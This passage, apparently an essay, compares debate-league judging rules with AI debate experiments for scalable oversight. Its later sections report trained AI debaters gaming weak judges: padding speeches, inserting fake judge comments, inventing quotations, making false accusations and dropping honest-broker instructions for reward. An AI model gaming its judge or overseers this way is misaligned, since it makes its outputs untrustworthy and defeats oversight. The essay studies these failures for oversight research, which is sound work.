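The voter also has no particular home country, so debaters have to explain examples from their own country even if everyone in the room lives there. The Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook* uses a more local listener, the average American voter, and warns that excessive jargon may lose debaters marks.

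The imagined voter has an ordinary person's knowledge but reasons better, and is not swayed by sophistry or logical fallacies. Under the manual, judges may not reward irrational rabble-rousing even if they think an ordinary voter would have fallen for it. According to the manual, this voter is unlike most real people, and perhaps unlike any. The main difference from recruiting a retired nurse as a judge is that the nurse really doesn't know the jargon but may well fall for the rabble-rousing.

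Judges must guess what the imagined voter knows, and their guesses will differ, so some motions come with a short information slide that everyone sees. According to WSDC training material, the slide "upgrades" this voter with specific knowledge.

### Weak arguments that nobody answers

The ordinary voter, unlike a strict tabula rasa judge, would not accept an unanswered claim that national health insurance bankrupts every country that adopts it, because the claim contradicts common knowledge. WUDC judges otherwise keep to what the debaters said and should not invent rebuttals. They must not ignore a seriously implausible claim that nobody has answered, but they can give it very little weight.

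An unanswered argument with gaps in its logic often beats one that the other side has thoroughly rebutted, but it should lose to a well-reasoned argument that makes fewer unsupported assumptions. The number of arguments a speaker makes does not matter in itself, and teams may ignore claims that do not harm their side. In a debate about legalising drugs, for example, opponents need not answer the statement that some drugs are less harmful than others, because that alone is not a reason to legalise any of them. Making 26 quick points can help a negative team in policy debate a lot, but it does little for a British Parliamentary team unless the team explains why they matter.

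World Schools judges have more freedom. Under the WSDC (2025) rules, judges should mark a weak argument down even if the other team doesn't expose its weakness. But WSDC's *Judge Academy*, a set of training slides, tells judges not to lower a mark because they thought of a good rebuttal themselves. The two instructions are compatible if the judge considers only the argument's own gaps. For example, a judge could notice that a speaker never explained why hospitals would close, but could not object that the government might phase in the new rates. Judges will often find it hard to tell a gap in an argument from an objection to it.

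The slides also describe a team that falsely claims Britain made a million electric cars last year, and its opponents do not challenge the figure. A judge who works in the field knows that the true number is 39,000 but is not allowed to use this knowledge. So judges can dismiss absurd claims but have to let plausible falsehoods stand, which gives dishonest debaters a reason to invent moderate figures. In the American version of World Schools, opponents cannot ask to see the source.

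### Reaching a decision

A WUDC panel has a chair and several other judges, called wings, and all their opinions count equally. They have 15 minutes to agree on a ranking of the four teams and give each speaker a mark from 50 to 100. The manual suggests that the chair first ask the wings for provisional rankings, then focus on the pairs of teams they disagree about. If the panel has not agreed after about 12 minutes, the chair should consider a vote. Judges should not trade rankings, for instance by accepting a colleague's choice for first place in return for their own choice for second, because the panel could not justify the result to the teams.

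Discussion among judges helps when one of them has missed or misheard an argument, but it can also spread a confident judge's mistake. Wings and chairs rate each other, and organisers use these ratings to assign judges to later rounds. An ambitious wing may therefore hesitate to disagree with the chair, although the manual tells judges to stick to their view if they remain unpersuaded.

World Schools panels vote instead. WSDC's *World Schools Debating Championships Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2024) requires an odd number of judges, at least three, all with recent experience of judging at a high level. The team with the most votes wins. Judges must fill in their mark sheets separately before they confer. But WSDC's *Judge Training*, from the 2023 championship, puts a short discussion before the marking and invites judges to reconsider their decisions afterwards. Conferring first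 can make the judges' mistakes less independent, so the vote is less likely to correct them.

### What poor delivery costs

World Schools judges mark each main speech out of 100, with 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy, which covers the choice of issues and the structure of the speech. Main speeches receive between 60 and 80 in total, with style and content each between 24 and 32. An average speech gets 28 for style, 28 for content and 14 for strategy, according to training slides from WSDC. Judges mark replies out of 50.

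In the invented score sheet below, the Proposition has better arguments than the Opposition in every speech, but its speakers mumble and stare at their notes. The Opposition is average throughout.

| Speech | Proposition style | Proposition content | Proposition strategy | Proposition total | Opposition total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 29 | 14 | 69 | 70 |
| Second | 25 | 30 | 14 | 69 | 70 |
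| Third | 26 | 29 | 14 | 69 | 70 |
| Reply | 13 | 14.5 | 7 | 34.5 | 35 |
| Team | 90 | 102.5 | 49 | 241.5 | 245 |

The Proposition gains 4.5 marks on content and loses 8 on style, so it finishes 3.5 behind. The worst possible delivery would lose a team 14 marks compared with average delivery, as many as the best possible content would earn.

Whether the Proposition loses the debate depends on how the judge uses the sheet. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Norms in World Schools Debate*, the team with the higher total wins. The 2023 training tells judges to decide first who won the important issues, then give marks that agree with that decision. If this judge thought the Proposition had won, the judge would have to add at least four marks to its total. This stops delivery from deciding the round by arithmetic, but some style marks will then reflect a decision the judge has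 already made.

British Parliamentary judges do not mark style separately. They give no credit to a forceful sentence that offers no reason for the team's position, or to a reason they cannot understand. Delivery still affects how much credit a reason earns, so a speaker who describes people falling into life-threatening poverty will do better than one who mentions "subsistence level deprivation". World Schools judges mark style separately, so an eloquent speaker with no argument still collects most of the marks available for style.

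Under the World Schools rules, speakers also should not read their speeches and should only glance at notes occasionally. This prevents debaters from reading prepared blocks at high speed. In the American version, speakers should talk at a conversational pace that an average person at the back of the room could follow.

### Questions during the speech

In both formats, opponents may stand and offer a point of information (a question or comment of up to 15 seconds), except during the first and last minutes of a main speech. The speaker may refuse any particular point but should accept about two. Two full-length points take up half a minute of a seven-minute speech, not counting the answers.

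Points of information let a team challenge a claim without waiting for its next speech. They also help the opening teams in British Parliamentary debate, who otherwise could not respond when the closing teams attack them in the second half. Under WUDC's manual, judges should treat a refusal to take any points as a sign that the speaker's arguments might not withstand them.

Debaters have found ways around this too. A speaker can refuse ten offers from a strong team and then accept the first one from a weak team. Some World Schools speakers announce at the start that they will take a point only at a particular moment, such as six minutes and 50 seconds, ten seconds before the time for points runs out. The training slides strongly discourage this. Opponents can also offer points every few seconds to disturb the speaker, or call out "on the law!" to make part of their point before the speaker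 accepts it. WUDC bans both. World Schools judges can add or deduct up to two marks for a speaker's use of points. Across three speakers this could total six marks, more than the gap in the score sheet above.

### Definitions and late arguments

In British Parliamentary debate, the first speaker defines the motion. If the motion is "This House would introduce national health insurance", defining it as free dental care for lighthouse keepers is invalid because that definition leaves out most of the cases that the words cover. Restricting the debate to the United States would normally be invalid too, unless the motion mentioned that country. World Schools has similar rules, based on what an ordinary intelligent person would think the motion was about.

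Normally only the first opposition speaker can challenge a definition, though WUDC also allows a challenge in a point of information during the opening speech. A challenger who wants to replace the definition has to supply a reasonable one and argue against that. Unlike a quick topicality argument in policy debate, a weak challenge uses up the challenger's own time, and WUDC's judges may penalise a frivolous one. A successful challenge doesn't win the debate by itself. Judges are not supposed to attack definitions on their own initiative, so an unreasonable definition stands if the Opposition doesn't object.

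The manual tells judges to handle other breaches the same way, by removing whatever advantage the breach gave. No breach automatically puts a team last. If a speaker takes no points of information, the opponents cannot ask for the win on that ground. This removes most of the incentive to make theory arguments.

The last speaker in a British Parliamentary debate may not add new arguments, because nobody could answer them. The speaker may still give new examples and rebuttals. Judges disregard a forbidden argument, so a speaker who makes one loses only the time spent on it.

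World Schools needs a rule like this even more, because the Opposition's third speech and reply come one after the other. The Opposition therefore speaks for 12 consecutive minutes, and the Proposition has four minutes to answer. If the Opposition made one point every 30 seconds, the Proposition would have ten seconds to answer each of the 24 points, which is worse than in high school policy debate. The rules reduce the problem by banning new arguments in replies and allowing third speakers only a small new argument that their first speaker announced. Judges also don't treat every unanswered point as true, so the Proposition can concentrate on the main issues.

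A team can still save a powerful rebuttal for its third speech. The training slides tell judges to raise that speech's content mark and lower its strategy mark, with the advice "Epiphanies are great, but you should have them earlier". Since content carries twice as many marks as strategy, the delay might still benefit the team.

### Speed, stock arguments and vocabulary

The manual lists speaking too fast and using technical jargon among the things that can make an argument unpersuasive, but judges apply a different test to each. They should ignore jargon that the imagined voter would not understand, even if they understand it themselves. Speed counts against a speaker only when the judges in the room can't follow, and most of them have a lot of practice following fast speech.

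Speaking faster also still helps debaters, because the manual says that an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on how many plausible reasons support it. A seven-minute speech has 1,050 words at 150 words a minute and 1,540 at 220, which is enough for several more reasons. Debaters therefore have some incentive to speak as fast as an experienced judge can follow, though much less than if every dropped argument counted as true. There seem to be no measurements of changes in speaking rates at WUDC comparable to Southworth's for American finals. The American rule about the average person at the back of the room handles this better, because it applies the ordinary-listener standard to speed as well.

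As in American parliamentary debate, short preparation favours reusable arguments. A team with 15 minutes to prepare a case on national health insurance will probably use general points about free choice or the state's duty to the poor. The manual explicitly allows this. If a team shows that war is always wrong, judges must not dismiss the argument as too generic for a debate about invading North Korea. This is reasonable, since a good general argument is still good, but it means that judges partly reward skill in fitting memorised arguments to new motions.

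The format has also developed its own vocabulary. For example, "knifing" means contradicting the other team on one's own side, and an "extension" is a closing team's new material. Debaters can usually avoid these words in speeches, and judges should not reward their use, but newcomers need to know the ideas behind them. The manual's compilers said they wrote it partly because so much unwritten insider knowledge put debaters without coaches at a disadvantage.

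### Speaking position

A team earns three points for coming first, two for second, one for third and none for last, so if position made no difference, each position would average 1.5 points. *Motion Statistics*, on the tournament results site Calicotab, gives the averages for a 2025 tournament. The table also includes early rounds from three other tournaments on the site.

| Round | Debates | Opening Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Government | Closing Opposition |
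|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calicotab, 2020: historical redress | 40 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Calicotab, 2021: media funding | 26 | 1.58 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Calicotab, 2021: anonymous Supreme Court justices | 26 | 1.08 | 1.81 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| Calicotab, 2024: banning election polls | 13 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| Calicotab, 2024: banning non-compete clauses | 13 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
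| Calicotab, 2025: campaigning against Greek life | 29 | 1.17 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| Calicotab, 2025: the Liverpool model in sport | 29 | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| Average, weighted by debates | 176 | 1.31 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.59 |

The Opposition did better in six of the seven rounds. Opening Government, which defines the motion and speaks first, did worst overall. Speaking in the second half gave no clear advantage, since the opening teams averaged 1.49 and the closing teams 1.51. In a round of 29 debates, chance would typically move a position's average by about 0.2 points, so most of the individual figures mean little. The large gap in the round on anonymous justices probably has more to do with the motion than with the format.

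Over a tournament, the effect is small but could matter. Because nine preliminary rounds do not divide evenly among four positions, a team may draw Opening Government once more than a rival and Opening Opposition once less. On these averages, it would lose about a third of a point. Teams can still win from Opening Government, as the champions did in the Sofia final.

### Accent, nationality and politics

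Both formats tell judges to ignore accents, and World Schools judges must mark students who speak English as a second language as if they were native speakers. The training slides also exclude a naturally harsh or high voice from style. But style still includes vocabulary, tone and varied pace, which are easier for someone debating in a first language, so a judge can follow the rule on accents and still give that speaker more marks.

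*Summary for Debaters*, an analysis of 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024, looked for this kind of bias. It found that speaker points, once adjusted for a distortion in the ranking system, put teams with English as a second or foreign language at no greater disadvantage than team points did. It also found that total speaker points predicted elimination-round results better than team points did. Its companion paper, *Punished for Doing Well*, simulated tournaments with unbiased judges and found that ranking by team points still disadvantaged stronger teams.

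This is good evidence that marks for speakers are no more biased than rankings of teams, but the same judges produce both. If they also preferred fluent native speakers when ranking teams, the comparison would not reveal it. Better prediction of elimination results has the same weakness, because the judges of those rounds may share the preference. Researchers could test for this preference directly by having actors with different accents deliver the same speeches to different panels.

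Nationality seems to have a clearer effect. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team* compared the make-up of judging panels with results and found a bias towards teams from judges' own nations. World Schools bars judges from judging their own country's team. WUDC has judges imagine a voter from nowhere, which is meant to limit similar bias but is a weaker safeguard.

Political opinions are harder to exclude, because no rule can produce a panel without them. In 2009 the Monash Debating Review published Eusebius McKaiser's article "The fate of conservative arguments in a liberal debate universe". The ordinary-voter standard lets political opinions affect decisions, because judges must decide whether a claim is "wildly implausible", and a judge who dislikes national health insurance may find claims in its favour implausible more readily than claims against it. Tabula rasa judging is meant to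 prevent this, but it requires judges to accept the claim about bankruptcy.

Blank-slate judging may not prevent political bias very well. *The "dirty slate"*, a thesis on American parliamentary debate, found signs of such bias in tournament results and in a survey of how people perceived the judging. Judges who think of themselves as blank slates still have to decide which argument was better when both sides have answered everything, and their opinions can affect that decision. The ordinary-voter standard at least makes the judge explain a ranking to the teams in terms of what an outsider would have found convincing. The teams can dispute that explanation in their feedback to the organisers, but the result stands.

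## The same exploits and remedies in AI debate experiments

Researchers who study AI debate choose questions with known answers, so they can count how often a judge is right, which debate leagues cannot do. Their debaters have rediscovered several of the tricks that student debaters use, and the researchers have responded with similar rules.

### Four techniques and 369 judges

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether such tricks win votes. They took detective stories with known solutions and had one AI system accuse the culprit and another accuse the innocent person whom readers had most suspected. The judges had not read the story. Each side gave an account of the scene, an accusation, and a rebuttal that could not contain new evidence.

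The researchers produced one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They had an AI system rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques. They applied each technique to each side in turn, in two versions, which made 64 manipulated debates and 68 in all. They recruited 400 people online, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. They excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute, which left 369 judges.

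| Technique | What the side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Used early information to colour what followed | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical language that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
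| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A shift of 8.6 points would turn an even split among judges into one of about 59 to 41. None of the four effects is statistically significant alone, and they are too close together to show which technique works best. The figure for verbosity also combines the effects of length and substance, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason.

The way the researchers selected debates probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Six AI models judged every manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. This selection is a reasonable stand-in for training, which also keeps whatever works on the judge, but it makes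 the result a poor guide to how much an average long-winded speech achieves.

The experiment also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent had written its rebuttal against the original version, so it could not point out a new fallacy or ask what a technical term meant. Exposing such things is an opponent's main job in debate, and one that could respond to the altered version might have undone part of the shift.

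Asked after voting, only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them discount it, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased after rejecting it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so these figures compare two different pairs of stories, and the gap could exist because one pair was easier to solve. If the groups were of similar size, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than tossing a coin.

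Of the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A ballot could ask judges to list the physical evidence before voting, but nobody has tested whether this would help, and the judges who mentioned evidence may simply have been more careful.

### The rules experimenters chose

Liu and colleagues were studying the judges, so they used a simple format. Earlier researchers had put more effort into the rules, and the first to get good results used student debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story.

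Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that software had confirmed were in the story. In one round, the debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions and chose whether to continue. Each extra round lowered the judge's score by as much as dropping from 83% to 80% confidence in the right answer would. The judge saw neither side's speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs.

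Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters never got to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. When the researchers replaced the students with the AI model GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy.

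Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Their debates had three rounds, and each side had 150 words per round. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The researchers also generated several versions of each argument and used the one that an AI model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, presumably because a persuasive liar in a debate faces an equally persuasive opponent.

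Most of these rules have a counterpart in student debate.

| Rule for AI debaters | Nearest rule for students | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal word limits | Equal speaking times | Nobody gains by speaking faster |
| Software confirms quotations | Cards and formal challenges | The check costs no time and nobody risks a loss by asking for it |
| Both sides write at once | Coin tosses and switching sides | Neither side replies first, but nobody answers the last speeches |
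| The judge asks questions | Cross-examination by opponents | Most leagues expect judges to stay silent |

The quotation check is the clearest improvement. Khan and colleagues' software marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. But a debater can still end a quotation early, and the opponent would then have to use up words quoting the rest.

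Simultaneous turns address the advantage that speaking order can give, though researchers disagree about which speaker it helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided alternating turns because earlier work had found that they could favour the second speaker, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues saw. Its debaters wrote at the same time, and it made a second copy of each debate with the order swapped. Khan and colleagues also had AI judges read every debate in both orders. A league can't run the same round twice, so it has to rely on the bias evening out over a season.

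In early tests with AI judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, although it seems useful for a confused judge to be able to say so. They left judge questions out of the debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

### What an equal word limit leaves open

A word limit works better than a time limit on speeches because debaters can't evade it by talking faster. It limits how much the judge has to read, but debaters can still pack more claims into the same number of words.

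Suppose two AI systems debate national health insurance for three simultaneous rounds under Khan and colleagues' limit of 150 words a turn. The dishonest side writes short assertions, such as the 15-word "Medicare rates would close a fifth of rural hospitals, as every serious study has found." A proper answer might take 50 words: "That study modelled rates applied at once with no state support, and gave a fifth as its upper limit. The plan phases the rates in over ten years and exempts rural hospitals. The study's own abstract says that closures fall sharply when rates change gradually, and other studies find none."

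The dishonest side can make ten claims in each of the three rounds, or 30 in total. The honest side has nothing to answer in the first round, so it can refute claims only in the second and third. Even if it gives up its own case and spends all 300 words on answers, it can refute only six claims.

| Words allowed per turn | Claims made | Claims refuted | Claims unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
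| 150 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 300 | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Whatever the word limit, 80% of the claims go unanswered, because the share depends on how much longer an answer is than a claim, as it did with the negative block in policy debate. A tighter limit leaves the judge with fewer unanswered claims, but it also gives the honest side less room for its own case.

A judge who counts unanswered claims as true would vote for the dishonest side at every word limit. But if the honest side picked six claims at random and showed that all six were false, a sensible judge would doubt the other 24 too. An equal word limit therefore works much better with a judge who reasons this way than with one who follows the students' rule about dropped arguments.

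### Training against a judge

In both story experiments, the debaters knew something that the judge couldn't look up, so debate could help just by getting them to reveal it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with AI judges who answered alone. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

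Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. One AI system solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, so neither had to defend a position it thought false. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. This was mainly because judges accepted fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge stopped checking the solution and repeated what the critic had said. Judges in student debates make a similar mistake when they read the flow instead of thinking about the argument. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

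These experiments used AI systems without further training. The original proposal was to train systems by rewarding them for winning, which gives them an incentive to look for the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model this way as both solver and critic on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker, fixed model as judge. The judge's votes were the only reward for good arguments. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

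In the researchers' first attempts, the critic had no word limit. Its speeches grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Within one training run, the critic had developed an equivalent of spreading, which took decades to become common in policy debate. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew as speeches went further over the limit.

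With these limits, training worked better than it did with a judge and no critic. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This stability may matter more in practice, since developers who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

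The solver trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions, a trick unavailable to student debaters. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The critic behaved more like student debaters. It often pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, much as a negative team might argue about the word "establish". Its instructions were to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got more reward for objecting. Leagues have the same problem when they urge debaters to behave well but reward them for winning votes.

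With a limit of 150 words, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic behaved much worse, regularly inventing quotations from the solver, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and writing in capitals. Software like Khan and colleagues' would catch the invented quotations but not the false claims about misreading.

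Adding a rebuttal by the solver greatly improved this weak judge's accuracy, bringing it close to the stronger judge's. This happened even though the solver answered the critic with capital letters and accusations of its own. The rebuttal did not help the stronger judge.

The word limits also had a drawback, since a critic with 100 words can't always explain a subtle mistake, even when an explanation would help the judge. The judge may be the larger obstacle. In a separate test, the critic learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

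An experiment that the research group Arcadia Alignment ran without training a model supports the same conclusion. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then had each side use the version that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

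The group also tested whether debate helped only because it used more text. Even when the solver could use as much text for thinking as the whole debate did, debate did better on programming and puzzles. However, choosing the most effective critiques was almost no better than using ordinary ones. The experiment covered only 28 selected problems, so a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

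### Panels of judges

Some student debate panels vote without discussion, while others discuss the round first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both methods on debates about little-known scientific developments, with 507 people across five conditions and several AI models as judges.

Among people who judged alone, debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When groups voted, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%, and when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 46% to 65%. Most of that gain came from the debates. The individual voters were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only one to four points. Three judges with that accuracy would reach about 66% by majority vote if their mistakes were unrelated.

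Discussion did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. The comparison with competitive debate is loose, because a World Universities panel has 15 minutes and must agree on a ranking, but the result gives some support to World Schools' practice of having judges fill in their mark sheets before they confer.

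AI panels gained even less. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. When three copies of one model had to agree on a verdict, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The researchers had told some copies to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. During discussion, judges in the minority changed their minds about three times as often as those in the majority, and more than ten times as often when the panel had to agree. Minority judges also changed their minds more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

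Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models did improve during discussion, from 58% to 64%. The judges had also been assigned different personal characteristics, so either these or the mix of models could explain the improvement. In student debate, a panel whose judges all came up through the same circuit may have a similar problem to a panel of copies of one model, though people differ more than the copies do.

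### A proof that honesty wins

Better panels and word limits make dishonesty less rewarding but don't rule it out. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a set of rules can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The other, Bob, can either show that her argument is too fragile or pick one of the smaller claims to examine. If he picks a claim, Alice breaks it down in the same way, and they continue until a person can judge what is left.

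Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 90 published papers support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers she misrepresented, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 60 at random.

Now suppose Alice says that only 46 of the 90 support the claim. A single mistake would overturn her majority, so Bob might have to check all 46. Li and colleagues measure this fragility by the argument's fractional block sensitivity. They give each smaller claim a weight, so that any group of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1, and they make the total weight of all the claims as small as possible. That total is the sensitivity, which is 4 in the first example and 46 in the second. Bob picks each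 claim with a probability proportional to its weight. The rules set a maximum sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if her argument exceeds it.

A limit on sensitivity would be harsh on policy debaters. If an argument needs every link in a chain to hold, its sensitivity equals the number of links. Under a maximum of 4, a debater who took ten steps to get from a health insurance bill to a nuclear war would lose without any discussion of the war. Under the closest student rule, in the World Universities manual, judges prefer arguments that make fewer unsupported assumptions, but they decide how much the fragility matters.

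Each further level of breakdown reduces Bob's chances. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Bob would need 191 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Each run requires one judgment from the person, whereas checking every item in a three-level breakdown where each item splits into 90 parts would require 729,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if they can use human judgment only by asking the person questions.

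The proof assumes that the question can be broken down without becoming fragile, that everyone agrees beforehand how the parts combine, and that an honest Alice can work out the truth of every part. It also treats the person's final judgment as correct by definition, so if a trick reliably fooled people on small questions, the resulting answer would count as true.

If the person made a random mistake in 1% of judgments and one lost run were enough to reject a claim, an honest Alice would win all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. A practical version would need to allow for some losses, and Bob would then need more runs to catch a liar.

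Proofs about rules also don't show what training will produce. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, had weaker guarantees for the same kind of question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in such a game on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives. Nobody seems to have trained models under Li and colleagues' newer rules yet.

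### Where the comparison with students breaks down

AI debaters can search for a judge's weaknesses far more thoroughly than students can. Arcadia Alignment generated about 52,500 pieces of text for each problem it studied, and that was meant as a low-compute substitute for training. Optimisation on this scale can lead a debater to use a trick almost every time. Kenton and colleagues' solver ended up impersonating the judge in nearly every answer, whereas most Lincoln-Douglas debaters never ask a judge to evaluate the debate after the first speech.

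Their model also learned to please the judge, and this skill carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are much the same on every question, while each maths problem needs its own method. Student debaters benefit in a similar way when they memorise theory arguments to use on any topic. With AI systems, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect behaviour on many others.

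AI debaters also mostly write, so a judge can reread difficult passages, which makes it harder to win by overloading the judge's attention. Length still helped the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, and verbosity had the largest estimated effect on Liu and colleagues' human readers. Unlike a lay judge at a debate tournament, an AI judge won't get lost because a speaker talks too fast. Debaters therefore have no need to simplify for it, and remedies that depend on the judge's limited patience don't carry over.

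AI judges have weaknesses of their own. A person would probably not accept a speech because it contained a note claiming to be from the judge. Human judges also learn to dismiss a trick after coaches who lost to it tell others. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment stayed the same throughout training, so a trick that worked once kept working. Results from one kind of judge may also not apply to the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate helped people but reduced the accuracy of one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85% to 79%, although that fall was not statistically significant.

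Without correct answers to check against, Kenton and colleagues would have seen the judge's approval rise and might have concluded that the training was going well. But developers who have the answers can usually reward correct ones directly, without a debate. Debate is meant for questions where they don't have the answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find persuasive but unsound arguments harder to recognise on those questions than in mathematics. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that training a model on its own verdicts without reference answers fails for a structural reason, because a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably track whether the answer is correct.
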